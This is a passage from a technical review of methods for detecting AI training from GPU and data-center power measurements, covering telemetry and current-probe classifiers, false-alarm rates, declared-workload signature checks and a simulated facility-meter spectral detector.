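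That study used A100 hardware and included a six-week inference power record from the summer of 2023, so its power levels are out of date. Training peaked at 97% of capacity and inference at 79%, which left the inference cluster room for more machines. The study's control system, POLCA, slows GPUs when power approaches the limit, and in simulations it allowed 30% more servers in the same cluster. An operator who added those servers would raise the site's average power and narrow the gap with training. Vercellino and colleagues later measured H100s and found that inference already drew about as much power as training. The difference in fast power swings comes from synchronization, which newer chips do not remove.

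The Wilkins simulation suggests that servers handling real traffic don't vary fully independently. The standard deviation of power was 58.3% of the average for a single server and 12.7% for the site. If the 240 servers had been independent, the site's figure would have been 58.3% divided by √240, or 3.8%. An average correlation of about 0.04 between servers would account for the difference. Much of that correlation probably reflects the daily cycle, since the site's power peaked in the afternoon and dropped overnight. Serving chips can thus be nearly independent from second to second and still move together over hours, so a meter can pick up a daily curve without any cadence near 1 Hz.

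Agents could weaken that independence. Wilkins and colleagues warn that when one answer triggers several further requests, bursts may become more correlated across servers. The Ant Group data show little sign of this within a single agent's work. Zheng and colleagues found that among pairs of requests that branched from the same earlier request and could have run in parallel, only 0.225% overlapped in time. Agents that work in a loop do send requests at roughly regular intervals, with a median of 8.3 seconds between starts. But one interval in ten was longer than 51 seconds, and thousands of agents start at different times, so their combined requests should not produce a spectral line.

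Scheduled work is a more plausible source of regular swings. Among automated tasks that recur on the platform, 88% belonged to groups that typically repeat at least every half hour. If many customers schedule tasks for round clock times, a site's power draw could rise briefly by a small amount every few minutes or every hour. Zheng and colleagues measured the spacing within each group of tasks, but not whether different groups run at the same time. Even if they do, these surges would come far less often than the power swings in most training runs.

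### What flattens or shifts one site's daily curve

A service with users around the world has a flatter daily demand curve than one with users in a single time zone. Suppose demand from each region swings smoothly between 100 units by day and 17.6 by night, as at Ant Group. If 70% of a site's users live nearby and 30% live 12 hours away, the site's traffic ranges from about 75 to 42 units, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 5.7. An even split would remove the daily cycle. Real user bases are less balanced. Chutes, for example, had about 315,000 users and still had a clear weekday peak. The timing of such a peak suggests where the users are, which may be far from the site.

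Routing can also split one user's work among several sites. Arya and colleagues studied 17 million model calls by Microsoft's Deep Research agent over eight days in June 2026. The average session used 4.5 deployments (running copies of a model) in three regions. Much of this spread probably comes from the agent's use of several models, because the software rarely moved calls to the same model between regions (0.9% of calls).

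Operators may be reluctant to move a session partway through because the move adds prefill work. When consecutive calls stayed on one deployment, the software could reuse 88.9% of the prompt on average. After a move to another region, it could reuse only 23.5%, so the GPUs had to run prefill on about seven times as much of the prompt. An operator can avoid this by choosing the site when a session begins, which would still shift load between sites.

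The grid might influence that choice in future. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the grid operator send an AI company a set of safe power schedules, and that the company distribute requests among its sites to stay within them. The scheme separates requests that need an immediate answer from those that can wait. It has been tested only in simulation, but under it a site's daily power curve could follow grid conditions more closely than it follows its users' habits.

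Operators can even out power draw at a single site by running work that can wait, such as summarizing a large archive, when user demand is low, though some batch inference also resembles training. They can also reassign idle servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described moving some of its servers from serving users to research and training at night. A site that does this may draw steady power around the clock while its activity changes twice a day. An hourly energy record would miss the change, but a faster meter might detect the power pattern of training at night.

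Agents flatten demand only if they start work without waiting for a person. On the Ant Group platform, automatic triggers started 35.8% of tasks, spread fairly evenly over the day. But these tasks had shorter prompts than the ones people started, and the largest of them made fewer requests than the largest human-started tasks, so traffic still fell steeply at night.

When a person starts an agent by hand, its load follows that person's schedule, however many requests the agent makes on its own. In Deep Research, the software issued 89% of model calls, an average of 9.4 for each user request. These extra calls multiply the load during working hours but move little of it to the night, unless the tasks run for many hours. At Ant Group, 99% of user-started tasks ended within 25 minutes. Load from coding agents also seems to follow working hours. *SMetric* (2026) reports that load peaks from 10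 a.m. to noon on two Alibaba clusters, each with thousands of chips, that serve only coding agents.

The typical agent request also has a much longer prompt than a chat message. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined about 2.2 million requests over four days and found a median of 50,000 to 100,000 prompt tokens and 200 to 500 answer tokens, in line with the Ant Group figures. The average Chutes request had about 5,800 prompt tokens and 410 answer tokens. If the stored results for such long prompts are lost, agent traffic needs much more prefill and draws more power for the same number of answers.

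## Classifying workloads from measurements on single GPUs

An inspector who monitors a single GPU has to judge what it is doing from a short recording. The usual tool is a classifier, a program fitted to recordings of known workloads and used to label new ones. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari built one that uses the chip's own telemetry, and Gargiulo and Kulp built one that uses a current probe. Both were 97 to 98% accurate. But neither study recorded a GPU serving many users at once, and when training is rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false.

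### Earlier work on scientific computers

The approach comes from shared supercomputers, whose operators want to catch misuse such as cryptocurrency mining. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one sensor on the power supply of a 36-server rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second while the rack ran scientific test programs one at a time. Their classifier identified three of ten programs without error but recognized only 3% of the samples from another. It did better on programs whose current varied in a distinctive rhythm than on programs with a steady draw, which it often confused with each other. Average accuracy fell when the researchers added recordings together to imitate several programs sharing the rack.

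In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on one IBM server with meters at the wall socket. Their classifier scored 98% on one version of a set of test programs and 85% on another version that divides the work differently. The score, macro-F1, counts both missed and false identifications and gives each program equal weight. Real machines also run programs that no classifier was trained on. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) grouped more than 60,000 jobs from the Summit supercomputer by the shape of their power curves. Their software could also flag a new job that didn't resemble any known group.

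*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a public contest to identify which of 26 neural networks was running in each of 3,430 labelled jobs, using about a minute of readings from seven GPU sensors. The organizers' best attempt was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of each job. With the first minute, accuracy was at most 83%, perhaps because different jobs load their data in similar ways. All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the contest did not test whether the sensor readings could distinguish training from inference.

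Later the same year, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised accuracy above 95% by summarizing each whole job instead of one minute of it. That figure may be too high, because many jobs used several GPUs and the researchers divided the GPU records at random between fitting and testing, so records from one job could end up in both sets. The two 2026 studies kept related recordings together.

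### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, using about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Software read nine quantities once a second, including two clock speeds and the amount of data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server.

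The researchers cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and computed 166 features of each, such as averages, ranges and measures of repetition. They then fitted a random forest, which puts each window through 400 decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no tests) and combines the results. They tested it only on runs left out of the fitting.

The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Accuracy was only slightly lower on new workloads, averaging 97.6%. Rahman and Tajdari measured this using only undisguised workloads, leaving out one at a time, fitting the classifier to the rest, and testing it on the one left out.

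Arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs per byte moved to or from memory, is a poor guide to whether the chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and about 35% had intensities within the range for training. In one common number format, prefill matched training almost exactly, though decode, which is limited mainly by memory, did not. A rule based only on intensity would therefore confuse training with prefill.

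For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose classifying workloads in two stages. The first stage separates AI from other work using all the features, which include power level, memory in use, how quickly memory use levels off, how much of the window the GPU spends idle, and how often GPU utilization jumps. The second stage separates training from inference using the shape of the signal and ignores absolute levels. It checks, for example, whether the power pattern repeats at a regular interval. It also uses autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings earlier.

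No single feature is enough to classify a workload. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, was right 89.8% of the time on the same data. The forest was about eight percentage points more accurate, probably because it uses combinations of features, such as how much power varies while memory use is climbing.

One reading a second is too slow to follow a training cadence near 1 Hz, so the classifier cannot track individual steps in such runs. Slower patterns may contribute, such as pauses to load data or evaluate the model. Absolute levels may also contribute, because the 98.2% figure appears to come from a single forest that uses all 166 features. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, which can hardly show a rhythm because they contain only five readings of each quantity.

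Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become a more important clue, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. But a monitor that reads only these nine quantities does not measure how many tokens the chip has processed, so high energy use could mean training or a lot of inference.

The classifier works on unfamiliar hardware if it is fitted to data from enough types of chip. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate whichever type they left out. Many workloads ran on several types, so this tests the classifier on new chips more than on new workloads. Classifiers fitted to a single data-center chip stayed above 90% on other data-center chips, but those fitted to a single consumer chip often fell below 50%, no better than chance. A regulator could avoid this drop in accuracy by collecting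 recordings from several data-center chips.

The tests covered at most eight GPUs in one server and did not include serving many users at once. The changing batches of real serving might make inference easier to distinguish from training's repeated steps. A GPU that runs only prefill for a busy service might be harder to distinguish. Disguised training was harder for the classifier to detect. In tests on 20 families of disguise, each left out of the fitting data in turn, the detection rate averaged 92.2% but fell to 42.6% for the hardest family, with no measured slowdown in training.

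### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 publicly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, on one H200. They ran each model for inference and for three kinds of training: fine-tuning all its weights, fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and training with several small batches before each weight update. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. They recorded each case ten times, producing 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second.

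Their classifier is also a two-stage random forest. It uses 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the signal. Most describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, and the rest describe how its strength changes over time. On models left out of the fitting, it correctly classified 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing training would have been right 55% of the time.

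The weight update is easy to recognize because it uses the chip differently from the rest of the step. In most of the recordings, a batch contained eight texts of 512 tokens. In the forward pass of an ordinary model, the GPU can use each weight for all 4,096 tokens, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the update, it reads each weight and its gradient, does a few calculations and writes the result back. The arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for memory, so the current becomes quieter.

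An idle GPU is also quiet, but its signal is mostly high-frequency noise, with a tone at 500 kHz. The update's signal is concentrated below 10 kHz, so the two are easy to tell apart. The probe does not respond to current changes slower than 34 Hz, but it can still recover the training cadence because the fast fluctuations weaken at each update and strengthen afterwards. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the strength of these fluctuations every two milliseconds, which is often enough to follow updates about a second apart.

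Much slower sampling reduces accuracy only slightly, because almost all of the signal lies below 20 kHz and the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Accuracy was 96.6% at the full rate and 94.6% with one reading kept out of every 256, or about 38,000 a second. Keeping twice as many readings gave a lower accuracy, 92.1%, so differences of two or three points between rates are probably noise. The slowest rate tested, about 38,000 readings a second, is still thousands of times faster than a typical facility meter.

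Every training trace contained at least one complete weight update, but five-second recordings made in practice would not always contain one. By the earlier estimate from Meta's figures, Llama 3's steps took about six seconds for most of the run and nearly twelve in one stage. A five-second recording started at a random moment would include a brief update about 83% of the time with six-second steps and 42% with twelve-second steps. Longer recordings would solve this, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test them.

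The inference recordings are also narrow, consisting only of prefill-style passes with the same batch size as training, and no decode. Prefill is the part of inference most like training, which makes the test harder in that respect, but a real serving GPU usually spends much of its time in decode. Kimpson (2026) independently rebuilt the classifier in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and ran it on the original recordings at 200,000 readings a second. It was 90.8% accurate, several points below what Gargiulo and Kulp report at similar rates, so the details of filtering and feature extraction seem to matter.

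The probe's detection rate on disguised training was 48 to 88% in the hardest of four tests, or at least 98% with an added rule. The disguises cut training throughput by 28 to 69%.

### Trust, access and scale

| | On-chip telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Nine quantities, once a second | One current signal, 10 million times a second |
| Data in the study | About 117 GPU-hours | About 1.3 GPU-hours of undisguised work |
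| Hardware tested | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs in a server | One H200 |
| Inference tested | Language, image and speech models, without multi-user serving | Prefill-style passes of 17 language models |
| Access needed | Software on each server | The supply cable of each GPU |
| Main weakness | The operator could falsify the readings | Someone must install and guard every probe |

The telemetry study has much broader evidence, but the probe's readings are easier to trust. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that telemetry would need before a regulator could use it against the owner of the hardware. The chip must deliver its readings by a route that the owner's software cannot change, and it must sign them so that nobody can replace them on the way. The regulator must also be able to verify that the monitoring program is the right one. Their 98.2% accuracy assumes that all three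 protections are in place.

Unaltered telemetry appears to be accurate. On a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a meter at the wall socket. Across 13 undisguised workloads, wall power rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. The test does not show whether an operator would pass on the chip's readings unaltered.

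The probe needs physical protection, and its position limits what it can measure. Kimpson points out that a probe on the supply cable misses the current a GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board. The H200 in these tests is a plug-in card with its own cable, but in many large training servers the GPUs draw all their power through the board they are mounted on, so a probe would have to go somewhere else.

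Operators may also worry that these measurements could expose secrets. Neither method reads a model's weights or its users' text directly, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who recovered a network's structure and weights from chips' physical signals. A probe that takes millions of readings a second might reveal more than an inspector needs. Sampling 38,000 times a second might ease that concern, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure what slower sampling would still reveal.

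Telemetry is far easier to extend to many GPUs than probing is. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. Probing every GPU in a run like Llama 3 would take 16,384 probes. At two bytes per reading, they would produce about 330 gigabytes a second at the full rate, or 1.2 gigabytes a second at the slowest rate tested. An inspector could instead probe a random sample. If a tenth of a site's GPUs were training, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

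### When few GPUs are training

Of the windows that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged as training, 97.4% were training. That share is high partly because training was common in their data. Their published rates imply that it made up a little over half of all windows. A regulator may be monitoring many more GPUs, very few of which are training.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 monitored GPUs are training, and the classifier classifies one window from each. At a detection rate of 98.9%, it flags 99 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it also flags 303 of the other 9,900. Only 99 of the 402 flags, about a quarter, are correct. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but most of its flags are wrong because the GPUs that aren't training outnumber those that are by 99 to 1.

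Computer security has long had the same problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues that the false-alarm rate limits a system for detecting break-ins because break-ins are so rare. Catching more of the training GPUs would hardly help here either, since catching all 100 would add only one correct flag to the 402. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1% for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.11% for 90% to be correct.

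### What repeated observation can add

A regulator can base its decision on several windows. Each flag multiplies the odds that a GPU is training by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. If the odds start at 1 to 99, one flag raises the probability of training to 25%, a second independent flag raises it to 91%, and a third raises it to 99.7%.

More observation also produces more false flags. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a GPU that never trains would collect about 88 false flags a day. An inspector who investigated every flag would investigate nearly every GPU. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a standard remedy in medicine, which is to repeat a test a fixed number of times and require a minimum number of positive results. Kimpson's system, which checks a GPU's current against its declared work,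 uses such a rule and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look wrong.

If errors in different windows were independent, the three-of-five rule would cut the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 0.027% and miss almost no training. In the example with 10,000 GPUs, it would leave about three false alarms instead of 303.

But the errors may not be independent. Suppose 1% of the 9,900 GPUs that are not training, or 99 GPUs, run a job that looks like training in every window, and the others produce occasional false flags at random. The overall false-alarm rate for a single window can still be 3.06%. The three-of-five rule removes nearly all the random errors but still flags those 99 GPUs, so about half of the remaining alarms are false, and watching for another week would not remove them.

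| Share of GPUs that are training | Correct flags, one window | Correct flags, three of five, independent errors | Correct flags, three of five, 1% always look like training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | more than 99.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 78% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 1% | 25% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 79% | 9% |

Kimpson found a case of such repeated errors. He refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their data and tested them on new recordings from an H200. The version fitted only to undisguised work wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill windows, while the version also fitted to disguised training wrongly flagged every prefill window and no decode windows. Because decode windows outnumbered prefill windows by five to one, the second version's average false-alarm rate was 16.7%. At a site that runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, it could flag the same prefill machines all day.

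Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that their classification errors persist too. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and never rose above 99.0% with longer ones, up to two minutes. If errors were independent from one five-second window to the next, combining two minutes of readings should have removed almost all of them. The comparison is rough, because a classifier for long windows does not just take a vote among short ones. Still, some runs probably resemble the wrong class from beginning to end. The study's 30-second windows also start 15 seconds apart, so neighboring windows share half their readings and are not independent evidence.

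Repeated tests are more useful if the inspector varies the conditions, for example by recording the GPU at another time of day and under a different load. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, a medical paper, recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test where one is available. A probe could serve as a second test after telemetry, but prefill may mislead both. Its arithmetic intensity is similar to that of training, and it misled one version of the probe's classifier. Comparing the GPU with recordings of its declared work, or checking whether activity on many GPUs rises and falls together, would draw on different evidence.

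Even so, a single telemetry window could save an inspector a lot of work. In the example with 10,000 GPUs, the inspector would need to examine only about 400 by other means, and would miss one of the 100 that were training.

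## Checking a GPU's current against the work its operator declares

An operator can tell an inspector in advance which jobs its GPUs will run. The inspector can then record the current the GPUs draw during those jobs and look for anything that departs from the recordings, without knowing what hidden training would look like. Kimpson, who calls this a signature check, found no earlier experiment that had tried it with an external sensor, and published one in November 2026. The check caught nearly all the training on one GPU running one small model. A fleet would be harder to check, mainly because its permitted work keeps changing.

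### Two approaches and a hybrid

Scher and Thiergart propose signatures as an alternative to what they call the default approach, in which an inspecting country runs many kinds of work on its own chips, fits a classifier to the labelled recordings and applies it to another country's chips. They doubt power readings partly because the other country may use different models, different software or chips of its own design, so even its permitted work could look unlike the recordings. Coarse measurements such as utilization (here, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use) are also hard to interpret. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Scher and Thiergart guess that disguising training as inference would slow the training by about 20%,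 which they think a state could tolerate.

In a signature check, an inspector first gets temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs while the inspector confirms what they are and records measurements such as power and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector needs only the sensors, and asks to see the code again if the readings drift from the recordings or the operator introduces a new kind of job. Hidden training would then have to resemble particular jobs on particular chips, which is harder than just not looking like training.

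Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to serve a small number of popular models, so a few recordings might cover much of a fleet. The operator could use harmless prompts during the recording to keep sensitive ones from the inspector, since a model should produce much the same sensor readings whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. The code is more sensitive, and inspectors who see it might have to live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until the secrets they have seen are out of date.

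Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the inspector records the permitted work on its own similar hardware. The operator declares its jobs, and the inspector reruns random parts of them on a secured cluster to check the declaration. The inspector can also use this cluster to record the signature that each job should have. It then counts the hours in which the operator's chips match a confirmed job and treats the rest as unexplained. Nobody has to supervise a recording on the operator's machines, but signatures recorded on the inspector's chips must also be valid for the operator's.

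| | Default classifier | Signature check | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the recordings come from | Inspector's chips | Operator's chips | Inspector's chips |
| Needs examples of training | Yes | Only to test the monitor | Only to test the monitor |
| Must carry over between chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs the operator's code | No | Temporarily | Yes, to rerun declared jobs |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work looks like training | The work does not look like the declaration | The work does not look like the declaration |

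The hybrid would also take a lot of equipment. Baker and colleagues think small margins of error may require one sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### The test on one H200

Kimpson clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200, the type of GPU that Gargiulo and Kulp used, and took about 200,000 readings a second. The 62 runs totaled 23.4 hours. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million weights, about 1/2,400 the size of Llama 3. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idle time. Kimpson used recordings from different days to fit the check, set its threshold and test it.

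The check is an isolation forest, a program that measures how unusual something is. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features of each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. Each of the forest's 500 trees picks a feature at random and divides the windows into two groups at a random value, then repeats this within each group. A window that resembles many others takes many cuts to isolate, while an odd one is soon alone. The standard score is

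2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts that isolate the window and c is the number expected for a typical one. With the software's default settings, which Kimpson used, c is about 10.2. A typical window therefore scores 0.5. Kimpson's threshold of 0.629 flags windows that take fewer than about 6.9 cuts.

The forest was fitted only to declared work, but it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training disguised in five ways that Kimpson had not tuned to defeat it. On the test day it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

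For continuous monitoring, Kimpson started a new window every second and used the three-of-five rule to raise alarms. An alarm ended after five unflagged windows in a row. The test day's recordings of inference contained 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings didn't cut short. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for the 141 that began with no alarm on. An alarm was already on when the other 47 began, probably because of the episode before.

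The monitor still caught every episode under each alarm rule Kimpson tried, from two windows in three to five in five. A supervised classifier fitted to recordings from the same GPU also caught all 188, but it needed examples of AI training. If the episodes were independent, catching all 188 would put the true miss rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. They all came from one model on one chip on one day, so the miss rate elsewhere could be higher.

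The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours that were idle. Only 28 minutes were decode, and none were prefill. Decode produced no false alarms, but in so short a time the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate would be a problem at scale, because at that rate 10,000 idle GPUs would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour.

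An alarm also does not show that the GPU was training. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and such work scored about as high as training. The monitor flagged every window of a run that performed training's computations but discarded each weight update, so no model learned anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

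### How a missing job can silence the monitor

Kimpson used the declared work both to fit the forest and to set the threshold. The forest was fitted to 680 windows of decode, prefill and idle time. The threshold is the score that 5% of another 340 windows exceed. These came from a different day, and half were decode and half idle. If a permitted job is missing, the effect depends on which set lacks it.

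| Forest fitted to | Threshold set with | Threshold | Training episodes | Alarms on declared decode and idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | All 188 caught | One, during idle time |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | None |

Suppose the inspectors record only decode and use that recording for both purposes. An idle GPU's current is very different from that of a GPU running decode, so the alarm stays on almost continuously whenever the GPU is idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the inspectors can see that something is wrong.

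The arrangement in the last row of the table is more dangerous. The forest has no examples of idle time, so it gives idle windows high scores. Idle windows also make up half the threshold set, so they account for the top 5% of its scores. This raises the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training, and the monitor misses every episode. Declared work causes no alarms either, so the inspectors have no sign of a fault. Prefill is missing from both the forest's examples and the threshold set, which would normally cause constant alarms, but the high threshold prevents them.

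Testing the monitor on a sample of known training can expose the problem. The working monitor flagged every window of Kimpson's ordinary training runs, while the silent one flagged 0.17%. A monitor that fails this test is broken, but one that passes may still miss training whose signal is closer to that of the declared work, because ordinary training looks very different. Kimpson recommends choosing test samples that are as close to the declared work as the training an inspector is worried about. The check also fails if the reference recording is untrustworthy, much as comparing nuclear warheads with a template is worthless unless the template is genuine.

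### From one chip to a fleet

Kimpson's small model fits on one GPU, so its training involves no waiting for other chips, and its training steps are short. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete weight update. In a run with steps as long as Llama 3's, many five-second windows would contain no complete update. Those windows could resemble prefill, and Kimpson's recordings cannot show whether the check would flag them at a site that has declared prefill.

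The declared work in Kimpson's test was simple too. A busy serving GPU has a constantly changing mix of work and may also switch between models. One forest could accept decode, prefill and idle time together, so an inspector may not need a separate one for each job. But each new job broadens what counts as normal, and the scores in Kimpson's test already overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while nearly all training windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson did not test how the overlap grows as more jobs are declared.

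Signatures can also drift when the declaration stays the same. Kimpson fitted a simplified check to ten windows of decode from about four minutes of one run. It flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. The full check, with recordings from several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each at the start of a run. Idle time was less stable, with 9% flagged on one day and 0.1% the day before.

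Some of the idle signature may come from the instrument. Kimpson recorded without an anti-aliasing filter, and in idle recordings the resulting false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. An inspector with different equipment might therefore need new recordings. The type of GPU could also matter, since NVIDIA (2024) rates the plug-in card that Kimpson used at up to 600 watts and the H200 module for its multi-GPU servers at up to 700.

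Software changes faster than hardware. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, usually releases a new version every two weeks, according to *New VLLM Release*, a discussion on its forum. Several of vLLM's 124 blog posts for 2026 announce support for a new model on the day of its release. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX™* that inference software improves every day, partly through changes to kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. A new kernel can alter how a chip alternates between calculating and waiting for memory, which would probably change its current. SemiAnalysis already repeats its *InferenceMAX* speed tests for new software versions because fixed benchmarks quickly become obsolete.

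Making new recordings would take little computing time. If an operator serves 20 models on three types of server, and an inspector records prefill and decode separately for each combination, there are 120 jobs to record. Recording each for 14 minutes, the length of Kimpson's reference runs, on three different days would take 84 GPU-hours. Repeating this every two weeks would take about 2,200 GPU-hours a year, or a quarter of one GPU's time.

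The greater drawback is that an inspector who has to confirm the code every two weeks has almost permanent access, whereas the main advantage of a signature check is that access can be brief. An agreement could make operators delay each update until an inspector has recorded it, but they would then lose some of the gains from faster software.

Another option is to make new recordings only when an update causes alarms. An update that leaves the signature unchanged would need no inspection, and one that changes it would usually be obvious. But after an alarm, the inspector must refit the forest as well as reset the threshold. Adding the new work only to the threshold set would stop the alarms but could also stop the monitor from detecting training, as idle time did in Kimpson's test.

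The hybrid could reduce the number of visits, because an inspector with its own cluster could record each new version's signature before the operator starts using it. The inspector would still need the operator's code, but could examine it under security that both sides agree on. Kimpson used only one H200, so it is not yet known whether a signature recorded on one is accurate enough to check another.

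## Simulated detection from facility meters and substations

A signature check needs a sensor on every GPU it covers. A single meter on a building's power feed could cover all of them, provided the rhythm of training is still detectable there. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for such a meter in October 2026. They had no recordings from a real site, so they tested it only on simulated power traces, where it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Researchers at Michigan State University have simulated a related method, which compares several substations to see whether their loads rise and fall together.

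### The simulated site

For training, Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's two-phase model, with a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. In that model, each run's cadence is fixed apart from random variation between steps. In a real run, one slow component can delay every step. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating chips, busy processors and congested networks cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. They therefore let the cadence drift around its starting value and repeated their tests with increasing amounts of drift.

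The main training run gets 90% of the simulated site's peak AI power. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. At the comparison site, inference replaces the main run and the eight small jobs stay. The detector therefore has to pick out one large run at a site where smaller runs also leave weak spectral lines.

Ko and Zhu's paper has no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own. It starts from a constant load at half the peak power. Decode adds random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, typically 40% of the peak in size. A slower random factor varies their size over about five seconds, to imitate models that do uneven amounts of work because they send each token to only some parts of the network. Prefill adds 0.1-second pulses at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average.

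The structure of the simulated inference load follows how serving software schedules its work, but Kimpson and colleagues chose the sizes of the fluctuations themselves, deliberately making them large, and did not check the model against measured traces. In the frequency range the detector searches, simulated inference varies more than training does. A real site running many independent copies of a model would probably vary much less. The riskier assumption is that inference has no steady rhythm. If it does have one in real serving, the false-alarm rate could be far above 1%. Other regular loads can also set off the detector.

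### Following a cadence that wanders

A cadence that drifts spreads its spectral line over many frequencies, so a detector that looks for one sharp peak can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also have to find a faint tone whose frequency slowly changes. They cut the power trace into short frames, compute a spectrum for each, and look for a path of strong frequencies that moves slowly from frame to frame.

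A 300-second trace with 20 readings a second contains 6,000 readings. The detector subtracts their average and cuts the trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the searched band, from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, contains 23 frequency bins. The resulting spectrogram is a grid of 36 frames by 23 bins that records how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame.

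The detector then divides each cell by the median of its frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is 0 for a cell at the median and about 3 for a cell with 20 times the median. Because each frame has its own median, a general increase in the site's fluctuations does not register as a line.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/J) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

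Here j indexes the frames and J is the number of frames, 36 in this case. A path has one bin, kⱼ, in each frame, and L(kⱼ, j) is the contrast of the cell at that bin and frame. The term |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is the number of bins the path moves between one frame and the next, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty per bin moved. The maximum is over all possible paths. Dividing by J makes scores from traces of different lengths comparable.

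The penalty determines which movements the path follows. Suppose a line has a contrast of 3. If it shifts by one bin and stays there, and the contrast of its old bin falls to 0, following it incurs a penalty of 1 once and gains 3 in every later frame, so the best path follows it. If the line jumps five bins for a single frame and then returns, following it incurs a total penalty of 10 and gains only 3, so the best path stays in the original bin.

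There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹, but the detector doesn't need to try them all. It goes through the frames in order and, for each bin, keeps only the best path that ends there. This procedure, called the Viterbi algorithm, still finds the best path exactly.

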